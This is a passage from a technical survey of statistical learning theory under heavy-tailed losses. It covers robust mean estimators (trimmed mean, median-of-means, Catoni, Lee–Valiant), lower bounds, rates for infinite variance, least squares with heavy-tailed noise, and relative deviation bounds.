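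Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, remove the need to split the sample. Given the values of the $k$-th smallest and $k$-th largest losses, the losses in between behave like independent draws from a bounded distribution, so Bernstein's inequality applies again. Their $k$ is $\log(4/\delta)$ rounded up, so they drop only 5 losses from each end at $\delta = 0.05$ and 16 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

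Their general bound has worse constants than the split-sample one. It comes close to the optimal constant if the moment of some order $p > 2$ about the mean is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma^p$, but only in very large samples. For $p = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, their theorem for a trimming level that works at several values of $\delta$ requires nearly a trillion observations even in the most favourable case. The trimmed mean also tolerates corrupted data. If an adversary can replace a known fraction of the sample, the trimmed mean's error is still within a constant factor of the best possible.

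### The smallest possible error

No estimator can improve on the order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, and two distributions are enough to prove this. One equals $c$ with probability $p$, the other equals $-c$ with probability $p$, and both are otherwise zero. (Adding $c$ to every value makes both non-negative and leaves the argument unchanged.) Their means are $pc$ and $-pc$, and both have variance $\sigma^2 = c^2p(1-p)$.

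Choose $p$ so that $(1-p)^n = \delta$. With probability $\delta$ all $n$ observations are then zero, whichever distribution produced them. The estimator returns the same number in both cases, and that number is at least $pc$ away from one of the two means. So for one of the distributions, the error is at least

$$pc = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \sigma\sqrt{e^{\log(1/\delta)/n} - 1} \;\ge\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

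with probability at least $\delta$. Randomizing the estimate can at most halve this probability.

The middle expression also shows why $\delta$ cannot be much smaller than an exponential in $-n$. If $\delta = e^{-an}$, a sub-Gaussian error would be a constant times $\sigma\sqrt a$, but the lower bound is $\sigma\sqrt{e^a - 1}$. This bound is $1.3\sigma$ for $a = 1$, $12\sigma$ for $a = 5$ and $148\sigma$ for $a = 10$, and it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sigma\sqrt a$. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves that no estimator can achieve a sub-Gaussian error with constant $K$ at $\delta = e^{1-5K^2n}$, even for Laplace distributions of known spread, whose tails fall exponentially.

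The exact trade-off for a known variance is now available, thanks to van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*. They treat the choice of $\psi$ as a convex optimization problem and recover the logarithmic shape that Catoni had simply proposed. The resulting estimator overshoots the mean by more than $\Delta$ with probability at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-n/2},$$

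and the same bound holds for undershooting. No estimator of any kind has a worst-case probability that falls at a faster exponential rate in $n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ the improvement on Catoni's bound is negligible. It is large when $n$ is barely sufficient. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the smallest sample that Catoni's formula allows is 30, where it gives an error of $5.4\sigma$. The optimal estimator's bound is $1.3\sigma$.

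### Why the estimator needs δ in advance

The number of blocks, the scale $\lambda$ and the trimming level all depend on $\delta$, so a learner who wants a different confidence level has to compute a different estimate. Devroye and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if the distribution is known only to have finite variance.

The proof uses Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events. Suppose each of $n$ observations is a Poisson count with mean either $1/n$ or $c/n$, so that the expected total is either 1 or $c$. If the observed total is $c$, the sample has the same conditional distribution under both means, so the individual counts provide no further evidence about which mean is correct.

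If the true mean is $c/n$, this sample is typical, so an estimator that is accurate at moderate $\delta$ must usually return a number near $c/n$. It returns the same number for this sample when the true mean is $1/n$, and is then wrong by about $(c-1)/n$. Under that mean, a total of $c$ has probability $1/(e\,c!)$, which is roughly $e^{-c\log c}$. A sub-Gaussian guarantee at very small $\delta$ would allow an error that large only with probability about $e^{-bc^2}$ for some constant $b$. For large $c$, $e^{-bc^2}$ is far smaller than $e^{-c\log c}$, so no estimator can meet both requirements.

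The probabilities in this argument can be absurdly small. In the simplified version that Lugosi and Mendelson prove, one of the two values of $\delta$ is below $e^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. In practice the difficulty is modest. Catoni's estimator with the fixed choice $\lambda = \sqrt{2/(n\sigma^2)}$ works for all $\delta$ at once, with an error of about

$$\frac{\sigma\,(1 + \log(2/\delta))}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

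This is not sub-Gaussian, because the logarithm is no longer under a square root, but even at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ it is only about twice the error of the tuned version.

According to Devroye and colleagues, a single estimator can be sub-Gaussian for a wide range of $\delta$ if we also know the variance up to a constant factor, know that the distribution is symmetric about its mean, or have a bound, relative to $\sigma$, on a moment of some order above 2. Their construction computes confidence intervals for $\delta = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, finds the longest run of intervals, starting from the smallest $\delta$, that all share a point, and returns the midpoint of their intersection. If the kurtosis is bounded, a different construction that truncates the data gives nearly the optimal constant $\sqrt2$.

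If the third moment is bounded, plain median-of-means with about $\sqrt n$ blocks works, with a suitable constant, for every $\delta$ down to roughly $e^{-c\sqrt n}$.

### When does robust estimation pay?

The table gives the guaranteed error for $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The last row is the actual error of the sample average on normal data, which no estimator can improve on in the worst case.

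| Estimator | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average (Chebyshev) | 0.045 | 10 |
| Median-of-means | 0.098 | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean (split sample) | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Catoni, tuned to $\delta$ | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Catoni, one $\lambda$ for all $\delta$ | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Average of normal data | 0.020 | 0.049 |

For a single mean at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), median-of-means has a worse guarantee than Chebyshev's inequality gives for the sample average. Its guarantee is better only when $\delta$ falls below about 0.006. Catoni's bound is better than Chebyshev's for every $\delta$ below about 0.23, but it requires knowing the variance. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the sample average would need 22.6 million observations for Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee the accuracy that median-of-means guarantees with 10,000.

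These are worst-case bounds, and their constants are partly artifacts of the proofs. On normal data, median-of-means at $\delta = 0.05$ has an error of about 0.025, while the bound is 0.098. Catoni's simulations suggest that robust estimates can help at ordinary sample sizes too. He reports confidence intervals more than 25% narrower for samples of 100 to 2,000 from mixtures of two or three normal distributions.

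A learner that compares many predictors needs a very small $\delta$ for each one. Catoni's example is choosing 10 variables out of 100, which gives $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ candidate sets. Suppose the learner fits one predictor for each set on one sample and tests them all on 10,000 fresh examples. For an overall failure probability of 0.05, the union bound requires $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per predictor. If every loss has variance at most $\sigma^2$, the error bound is about $186{,}000\sigma$ for the sample average (by Chebyshev's inequality), $0.33\sigma$ for median-of-means and $0.083\sigma$ for Catoni's estimator.

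Robust estimation helps when $\delta$ is small and overestimates matter as well as underestimates, as they do in ERM. If only underestimates matter and the losses are non-negative, the plain average can be enough even at small $\delta$. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the one-sided inequality guarantees that the true mean is at most $0.053\sqrt{M_2}$ above the plain average, which is as good as Catoni's bound if $M_2$ is close to $\sigma^2$.

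### The optimal constant without a known variance

Catoni's estimator has the optimal constant but needs the variance, while median-of-means doesn't need the variance but has a constant four times as large. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in $\mathbb{R}$*, showed that one estimator can avoid both drawbacks. It has three steps:

1. Compute a first estimate $R_0$ by median-of-means with about $\log(1/\delta)$ blocks.
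2. Give each loss a discarded fraction $w_i = \min(a(L_i - R_0)^2,\, 1)$, with $a$ chosen so that the fractions add up to $\frac13\log(1/\delta)$.
3. Return $R_0 + \frac1n\sum_i (1-w_i)(L_i - R_0)$.

The error of Lee and Valiant's estimator is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$ times a factor that tends to 1 as both $\delta$ and $\log(1/\delta)/n$ go to zero. Lee and Valiant don't say how large this factor is in a given finite sample, whereas Catoni's bound is explicit.

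The total of $\frac13\log(1/\delta)$ comes from rare events. Suppose a loss is 1,000,000 with probability 1/100,000 and zero otherwise, and let $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The sample average then equals the number $K$ of large losses, which is approximately Poisson with mean 10. Poisson counts are skewed, so a count far above the mean is more likely than one equally far below it. At failure probability $\delta$, the best correction for this skew is to subtract $\frac13\log(1/\delta)$ from the count. At $\delta = 0.05$ that is almost exactly 1, and the three steps above return about $K - 1$.

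On the same data, median-of-means with 24 blocks instead returns zero in about 92% of samples, because most of the blocks contain no large loss. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows an error of 31 here because $\sigma$ is about 3,162. A sub-Gaussian estimator can therefore be unaffected by the only losses that contribute to the mean.

Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, treat the trimmed mean, the clipped mean and Lee and Valiant's estimator, or close variants of them, as cases of one method. It starts from any first estimate and reduces the weight of losses far from it, by a total of about $\log(1/\delta)$ observations. If the first estimate comes from a separate sample and has error at most $r$ with probability $1-\delta$, the final error is at most a constant times

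$$(\sigma + r)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first estimate can therefore be crude. The sample median is good enough, even for a skewed distribution whose median differs from its mean. All these bounds are for the worst distribution with a given variance. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023) began the study of whether an estimator can do better on easier distributions.

For random vectors, such as gradients, the benchmark is again the average of normal data. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, with trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ and largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, the length of the error is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n} + \sqrt{2\lambda_{\max}\log(1/\delta)/n}$. The logarithm multiplies only $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest variance in any one direction. Simple extensions of median-of-means, and the vector version of the method of Catoni and colleagues, have a larger error,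 of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\log(1/\delta)/n}$. With 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the two formulas give 0.37 and 1.2, ignoring constants. Lugosi and Mendelson found the first estimator that matches the benchmark up to constants, but nobody knew how to compute it in reasonable time. Hopkins and others later found polynomial-time versions. The fastest methods, whose running time is proportional to the size of the data, still have the larger error.

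### An error in units of σ

Median-of-means, the trimmed mean and Lee and Valiant's estimator can all be computed without knowing $\sigma$, but their error bounds are multiples of $\sigma$, which may not be possible to determine from the data. By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, no method can turn such a bound into a finite interval that is reliable for every distribution with a finite variance. Lepski's method adapts the estimate to the unknown variance, but Catoni similarly notes that computing its error bound requires more information, such as a limit on the variance or the kurtosis.

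Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how much more. Their measure is the largest number $\gamma$ for which losses within a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n\gamma/\log(1/\delta)}$ from the mean account for at least a share $\gamma$ of the variance. A learner who knows a lower bound on $\gamma$, and has a large enough sample, can compute a valid interval from the data with length of order

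$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n\gamma}},$$

even though $\sigma$ itself is unknown. The product $n\gamma$ acts as an effective sample size. But the learner has to assume the lower bound. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval valid for every distribution with share $\gamma$ or more must have about this length even when the data come from an easier distribution, so the sample cannot supply a better $\gamma$.

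Rare catastrophic insurance claims are one example of a small $\gamma$. A loss of 1,000,000 with probability 1/100,000, and zero otherwise, is an extreme case. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma$ is about 1/100,000, so the effective sample size is a tenth of one observation. For $n = 300{,}000$, when the sample contains three large losses on average, $\gamma$ is 1. About 90% of samples of size 10,000 contain only zeros. Median-of-means then returns zero with a guaranteed error bound of $0.098\sigma$, or about 310, but the sample standard deviation is also zero, so it can't be used to estimate that bound.

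## How much slower is learning when the variance is infinite?

The error bounds of the robust estimators above are multiples of $\sigma$, so they are infinite for the Pareto loss with tail exponent 1.5. Suppose instead that the learner knows a number $M$ with $M_p \le M$, for some $p$ between 1 and 2. The smallest error that an estimator of the mean can guarantee is then of order

$$M^{1/p}\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

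This rate is the familiar $1/\sqrt n$ at $p = 2$, $n^{-1/3}$ at $p = 1.5$, and $n^{-1/11}$ at $p = 1.1$.

### Why this rate is the best possible

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, prove the upper bound for several estimators. The simplest one sets every loss above a cut-off $B$ to zero and averages the result. This lowers the mean by at most $M/B^{p-1}$, because $L \le L^p/B^{p-1}$ whenever $L > B$. The remaining losses lie in $[0, B]$ and have a second moment of at most $MB^{2-p}$, so Bernstein's inequality applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error is at most

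$$\frac{M}{B^{p-1}} + \sqrt{\frac{2MB^{2-p}\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B\log(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

For $B = (Mn/\log(2/\delta))^{1/p}$, each of the three terms is a constant times $M^{1/p}(\log(2/\delta)/n)^{(p-1)/p}$, and the constants add up to 2.75. Median-of-means reaches the same rate and does not require $M$, but its constant is larger.

The plain sample average's error shrinks with the same power of $n$. Only its dependence on $\delta$ is worse, and Bubeck and colleagues show that its error grows like $\delta^{-1/p}$. For $p = 1.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that factor is 10,000, while the corresponding factor for robust estimators, $(\log(1/\delta))^{1/3}$, is 2.4. Robust estimation therefore improves the dependence on $\delta$, but it can't restore the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

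Devroye and colleagues proved the matching lower bound with the same kind of pair of distributions that they used for finite variance. For non-negative losses there is an even simpler pair. One loss is always zero. The other is $C$ with probability $q$ and zero otherwise, with $C$ chosen so that $C^pq = M$. Its mean is

$$qC = M^{1/p}q^{(p-1)/p}.$$

We choose $q$ so that $(1-q)^n = \delta$, which makes $q$ about $\log(1/\delta)/n$. With probability $\delta$, a sample from the second distribution contains only zeros, as every sample from the first does. As in the finite-variance proof, the error for one of the two distributions is therefore at least $qC/2$ with probability at least $\delta$.

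With a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $q$ is about three in a million. When $M = 1$ and $p = 2$, the unseen loss can be as large as 578, which adds 0.0017 to the mean. At $p = 1.5$ it can reach 4,800 and add 0.014, and at $p = 1.1$ it can reach 105,000 and add 0.31.

### What the rate costs in data

If we set all constants to one, including $M$ and the logarithm, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes $n = \varepsilon^{-p/(p-1)}$ examples. The table shows this $n$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, next to the two proved bounds for $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

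| $p$ | Constants set to one | Every estimator needs at least | Average with cut-off needs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | 7,500 | 280,000 |
| 1.5 | $10^6$ | 370,000 | 77 million |
| 1.2 | $10^{12}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 1.1 | $10^{22}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ |

The gap between the proved bounds widens as $p$ falls because the exponent $p/(p-1)$, which is 11 at $p = 1.1$, also applies to the constants. This makes the first column only a rough guide at small $p$. The conclusion doesn't depend on that column, because collecting $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ examples at a billion per second would take more than 450 years. Halving the error multiplies the sample size by 4 at $p = 2$, by 8 at $p = 1.5$ and by 2,048 at $p = 1.1$.

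As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent $(p-1)/p$ goes to zero. At $p = 1$, the unseen loss can add the full $M$ to the mean however small $q$ is, so more data does not improve the worst case. The sample average still converges for each distribution with a finite mean, but no single rate holds for all of them.

### From one mean to a class of predictors

For a finite class, the union bound again adds only a term logarithmic in the number of predictors. The excess risk can be up to twice the largest gap, and offsetting this factor of two requires more data than before because it is equivalent to halving the error.

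Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, carry this out with a version of Catoni's estimator. They replace the quadratic term in Catoni's condition by a $p$-th power and require

$$-\log(1 - x + C_p|x|^p) \le \psi(x) \le \log(1 + x + C_p|x|^p),$$

where $C_p$ is the smallest constant for which such a function exists ($C_2 = 1/2$). The learner solves Catoni's equation with this $\psi$ for each predictor and chooses the one with the smallest estimated risk $y$. If the $p$-th moment of every loss about its mean is at most $v$ and $n$ is large enough, the excess risk over a finite class is at most

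$$8\,(2^{p-1}C_p v)^{1/p}\left(\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For infinite classes, Fang and colleagues use chaining, which approximates the class by a sequence of finer and finer finite sets. If the class is not too rich, the excess risk still falls like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. Their first theorem requires the losses of any two predictors to differ by a bounded amount. Absolute error satisfies this whenever the predictions are bounded, even if the outcomes are not. The complexity term in that theorem has a constant in the hundreds, so the bound is more useful for its rate than for its numerical value. For squared error, they use a second theorem, whose bound includes a power of $1/\delta$ in a term that vanishes as $n$ grows.

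The estimated risk is also practical to minimize. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights proportional to $\psi'(\lambda(L_i - y))$, so examples with very large losses get little weight. A faster version updates the risk estimate at each step instead of solving for it, and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary gradient descent on a small neural network.

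Fang and colleagues tested their method on linear regression problems with 2 to 32 coefficients and symmetric Pareto noise. When the tails were heavy, it recovered the coefficients better than plain averaging of gradients, truncation or robust estimation of each gradient coordinate. It also had the lowest prediction error when they fitted a two-layer network to 2,000 noisy points from curves such as a sine wave.

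However, the regression runs do not test the theorem. For $p = 1.5$, the noise had tail exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the noise's moment of order 1.5 was infinite in every run. With exponents of 1 or below, even the expected absolute error is infinite. The runs are evidence that down-weighting large losses can recover a good predictor in cases the theory does not cover.

### A bound through the learner's dependence on its sample

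Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, obtain the same power of $n$ without measuring the richness of the class. Their bound depends on how strongly the learner's output depends on its sample. Let $P(h \mid S)$ be the probability that a randomized learner returns $h$ after seeing $S$, let $P(h)$ be its average over samples, and let $r = p/(p-1)$. The dependence is

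$$V_r = \sum_h P(h)\left(\mathbb{E}_S\left|\frac{P(h \mid S)}{P(h)} - 1\right|^r\right)^{1/r},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous classes. If $v$ again bounds the $p$-th moment of every loss about its mean, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[R(\hat h) - \hat R(\hat h)]\right| \le (2v)^{1/p}\, n^{-(1-1/p)}\, V_r.$$

The proof first uses Hölder's inequality to separate the dependence from the losses. It then uses a 1965 inequality of von Bahr and Esseen, which bounds the $p$-th moment of a sum of independent, mean-zero variables by twice the sum of their $p$-th moments.

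The bound covers only the average gap over all samples, so it gives no failure probability $\delta$. The rate also requires $V_r$ to stay bounded as $n$ grows, which is plausible for a learner that adds a lot of noise to its output, but not for ERM. If a deterministic learner returns each of $K$ predictors for an equal share of samples, $V_r$ is about $K^{1/p}$. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $p = 1.5$, that is about 100, and offsetting it takes a million times as much data, compared with about three times as much for the union bound.

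### How many moments of the noise does least squares need?

These rates are for the worst distribution with a given moment, and regression can do better. Suppose $y = f(x) + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, and $f$ belongs to the class. The squared error of $h$ minus that of $f$ is

$$(h(x) - f(x))^2 - 2\xi\,(h(x) - f(x)).$$

The term $\xi^2$ has cancelled, so if predictions are bounded, comparing two predictors requires moments of the noise, not of its square. The comparison can be well defined even when the noise has infinite variance and every predictor has infinite risk.

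Han and Wellner (2017), in *Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors*, work out the rate for this setting. They measure the richness of the class by an entropy exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 2: approximating every predictor to within a distance $s$ takes about $e^{s^{-\beta}}$ predictors. If the noise has slightly more than $m$ finite moments, the excess risk of least squares is of order

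$$\max\left(n^{-2/(2+\beta)},\; n^{-(m-1)/m}\right).$$

The first term is the usual rate for normal noise. The second is the rate for estimating a mean with $m$ moments, which now also applies when $m$ is above 2. The first term dominates when $m \ge 1 + 2/\beta$.

| Entropy exponent $\beta$ | Example on an interval | Usual excess risk | Moments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | functions with bounded slope | $n^{-2/3}$ | 3 |
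| 0.5 | functions with bounded second derivative | $n^{-4/5}$ | 5 |
| 0.1 | functions with ten bounded derivatives | $n^{-20/21}$ | 21 |

Simpler classes need the noise to have more finite moments to reach their usual rate, because that rate is fast and so the noise limits learning sooner.

Up to logarithmic factors, the second term is unavoidable for some classes. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the true function is zero, and every other predictor equals 1 on some interval and 0 elsewhere. The largest of $n$ noise values is about $n^{1/m}$, and an interval of width $w$ around it contains about $nw$ examples. Predicting 1 on that interval adds about $nw$ to the sum of squared errors and subtracts about $2n^{1/m}$, so it gives a smaller sum than the true function whenever $w < 2n^{-(m-1)/m}$. If the class has no intervals narrower than half that limit, least squares picks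 a predictor whose excess risk $w$ is of the order of the second term. With a million examples and $m = 2$, one noise value near 1,000 is enough to make least squares predict 1 on an interval of width 0.001.

Minimizing absolute error avoids this, because a noise value of 1,000 then has no more influence on which function is chosen than a value of 10. Han and Wellner note that this method reaches the usual rate when the noise has only a first moment, provided the noise has median zero and a smooth density. Least squares is also less sensitive to large noise values over some function classes. For increasing functions, $\beta$ is 1, so the general theorem requires three moments, but two are enough because an increasing function can't jump up to fit one observation in the middle of the data and then come down again.

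Even when the rate is the usual one, the failure probability in Han and Wellner's bound falls only like a power of the error. And the theorem needs the noise to be independent of the inputs. Suppose $y = ax + \xi$ with $\xi = \pm x$, each sign equally likely. The least-squares estimate of $a$ then has error

$$\frac{\sum_i \pm x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

If $x^2$ barely has a finite mean, this can shrink more slowly than any chosen power of $n$. Han and Wellner modify the example so that the noise has as many finite moments as desired. So when noise and inputs are dependent, no condition on the moments of the noise alone can guarantee the usual rate. Mendelson's small-ball method allows such dependence but puts conditions on the class instead.

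### When do fast rates survive?

Rates faster than $n^{-1/2}$ usually rely on the Bernstein condition. Write $D_h = L(h,z) - L(h^*,z)$ for the excess loss of $h$ on one example. The condition requires constants $B$ and $\gamma$, with $0 < \gamma \le 1$, such that every predictor in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[D_h^2] \le B\,(\mathbb{E}[D_h])^\gamma.$$

Nearly optimal predictors then have excess losses with small variance, which makes them easier to compare with $h^*$. If the excess risk is $\rho$, the random error in the comparison is about $\sqrt{\rho^\gamma/n}$. This error equals the excess risk when $\rho = n^{-1/(2-\gamma)}$, which is $1/n$ for $\gamma = 1$.

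The Bernstein condition can hold even when the loss has infinite variance. In the regression above, if predictions differ from the truth by at most $G$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[D_h^2] \le (G^2 + 4\sigma^2)\,\mathbb{E}[D_h]$. So $\gamma = 1$, even if the noise has an infinite fourth moment and the squared error an infinite variance. But the interval example also satisfies this condition, and its excess risk under least squares falls only like $n^{-1/2}$ when $m = 2$. For unbounded losses, the Bernstein condition must therefore be combined with some control of the tail.

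*Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (2016) adds a moment condition on the largest loss that any predictor in the class suffers on an example. Suppose this largest loss has $r$ finite moments, and approximating the class to within $s$ takes about $s^{-C}$ predictors, where $C$ is roughly the number of parameters. ERM then achieves every rate $n^{-b}$ with

$$b < \frac{1 - 2\sqrt{C/r}}{2-\gamma}.$$

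The theorem allows $\gamma$ to differ between parts of the class, and the smallest value determines the rate. As $r$ grows, the rate approaches the one for bounded losses. But even with $\gamma = 1$, the rate is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ only if $r > 16C$. A class with ten parameters therefore needs more than 160 finite moments, and a loss with a power tail and that many finite moments is heavy-tailed only in a technical sense.

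Grünwald and Mehta put separate conditions on the two tails of the excess loss $D_h$. The central condition requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta D_h}] \le 1$ for some $\eta > 0$ and every $h$, which limits how often a worse predictor can have much lower loss than $h^*$. Squared error with power-law noise $\xi$ violates this condition because $-D_h$ contains the term $2\xi(h-h^*)$, whose exponential moment is infinite. Weaker versions of the condition still allow fast rates.

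The other tail needs what they call the witness condition. For some level $u$ and some fraction $c > 0$, every predictor must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[D_h \mathbf{1}\{D_h \le u\}] \ge c\,\mathbb{E}[D_h],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{D_h \le u\}$ is 1 if $D_h \le u$ and 0 otherwise. A fixed share of each predictor's excess risk must therefore come from examples of moderate size. This is automatic when excess losses are bounded. It fails for a class that contains, for every small $q$, a predictor that matches $h^*$ except for an extra loss of $10/q$ with probability $q$. Each of these predictors has an excess risk of 10, but for any sample size, some of them will almost always look exactly as good as $h^*$.

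## What can be guaranteed for every predictor at once when only a moment is bounded?

Uniform bounds also fail for a class whose predictors have ever rarer and larger losses, like the one that violates the witness condition. In a simple version, the examples $z$ are drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and for every $q$ between 0 and 1 a predictor $h_q$ has loss $10/q$ when $z < q$ and zero otherwise. Every $h_q$ has risk 10, but those with $q$ below the smallest observed $z$ have zero empirical risk, however large the sample.

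This class is about as simple as an infinite class can be, because the sets on which a loss exceeds some level are the intervals $[0,q)$, which have VC dimension 1. Every predictor's loss also has a finite second moment. A guarantee for the whole class therefore needs either one limit on the tails of all predictors or an error that can be larger for predictors with heavier tails.

### Envelopes

The older remedy, which Dudley, Pollard and Haussler used in the 1980s and early 1990s, is an envelope, a function $F$ with a finite mean such that $L(h,z) \le F(z)$ for every predictor $h$ and every example $z$. For any level $B$, the examples with $F(z) > B$ add at most $\mathbb{E}[F\,\mathbf 1\{F > B\}]$ to the risk of every predictor, and this amount goes to zero as $B$ grows. All losses on the remaining examples are at most $B$, so the arguments for bounded losses apply.

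The class above has no envelope with a finite mean. At the point $z$, an envelope must be at least $10/q$ for every $q > z$, so it must be at least $10/z$, which has an infinite mean.

In importance weighting, the weight $w(z)$ is the target probability divided by the sampling probability, and it has mean 1 under the sampling distribution. If the original loss is at most 1, the weight is itself an envelope for the weighted loss. More generally, if $F$ is an envelope for the original loss, then $wF$ is one for the weighted loss, and its mean is the mean of $F$ under the target distribution. The second moment of $wF$ can be infinite, however, and without a bound on some moment above the first, the envelope argument shows that the largest gap goes to zero but gives no rate. This somewhat qualifies the claim by Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri that importance weighting, too, often has no suitable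 envelope, even for common distributions.

### Relative deviation bounds

The alternative is to let the error depend on the predictor. For the zero-one loss, the empirical risk has standard deviation $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, so a predictor that is rarely wrong has a much smaller random error than one that is wrong half the time. Relative deviation bounds divide the gap by $\sqrt R$, which puts all predictors on roughly the same scale. Let $N$ be the largest number of different ways in which the class can label $2n$ examples, and let $A = \log N + \log(4/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

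$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{R(h)\,A}{n}}.$$

If the class has VC dimension $d$, then $\log N \le d\log(2en/d)$. For $d = 10$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this makes $A$ about 136. A predictor with no errors on the sample has a risk of at most $4A/n$, or 0.00055. A bound on the undivided gap would be of order $\sqrt{A/n}$, or 0.012.

The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. It relies on the fact that a binomial count from $n$ trials, with success probability above $1/n$, is at least its mean with probability more than 1/4. Machine-learning papers used this fact for years, but according to Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, none proved it before Greenberg and Mohri did in 2013.

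### From events to losses

To get from the zero-one loss to an unbounded one, Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri write the risk as an integral of its tail, $R = \int_0^\infty \Pr[L > t]\,dt$. The empirical risk is the same integral with $\widehat{\Pr}[L > t]$, the fraction of the sample with a loss above $t$. For each predictor and each level $t$, "the loss exceeds $t$" is an event, so its indicator is a zero-one loss. The relative deviation bound, applied to all these events at once, gives

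$$\Pr[L > t] - \widehat{\Pr}[L > t] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\Pr[L > t]}, \qquad \varepsilon = 2\sqrt{A/n},$$

where $N$ and $d$ now refer to the class of events. Integrating over $t$ bounds the gap $R - \hat R$ by $\varepsilon\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\Pr[L>t]}\,dt$.

If $M_p$ is finite for some $p > 2$, Markov's inequality shows that the integrand falls at least as fast as $t^{-p/2}$, so the integral is finite. The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

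$$R \le \hat R + 2\Lambda_p M_p^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}}, \qquad \Lambda_p = \left(\frac12\right)^{2/p}\left(\frac{p}{p-2}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The constant $\Lambda_p$ is 1.19 at $p = 4$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 2.

At $p = 2$ the integral can diverge, though only barely, and the proof splits it into three ranges. Below $t_0 = \frac12\sqrt{M_2}$, the probability is at most 1, so this range adds at most $\varepsilon t_0$. Above $t_1 = t_0/\varepsilon$, the proof ignores the sample and bounds the gap by $\Pr[L>t]$ itself. In between, it uses $M_2 = \int_0^\infty 2t\Pr[L>t]\,dt$ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

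$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\sqrt{\Pr[L>t]}\,dt \;\le\; \sqrt{\int_{t_0}^{t_1} 2t\Pr[L>t]\,dt}\;\sqrt{\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\frac{dt}{2t}} \;\le\; \sqrt{M_2}\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Handling the last two ranges in a single application of Cauchy–Schwarz gives, for $\varepsilon < 1$,

$$R \le \hat R + \varepsilon\sqrt{M_2}\left(\frac12 + \sqrt{1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. It holds even for the class of predictors $h_q$. For $h_q$, $\sqrt{M_2}$ is $10/\sqrt q$, so a gap of 10 is only $\sqrt q$ times $\sqrt{M_2}$, and $\sqrt q$ is small whenever the loss is rare enough for the sample to miss it.

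For $p$ between 1 and 2, the proof divides by the $p$-th root of the probability instead of its square root, and uses Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, in the middle step. The gap is then at most $M_p^{1/p}$ times a quantity of order $\sqrt A\,n^{-(p-1)/p}$, again up to a logarithmic factor. The power of $n$ is the same as for estimating a single mean.

A bound also holds in the other direction, on $\hat R - R$, but it contains the empirical moment in place of $M_p$. A single huge loss in the sample raises both the empirical risk and the empirical moment, so the two bounds still don't give a useful guarantee on the excess risk of ERM.

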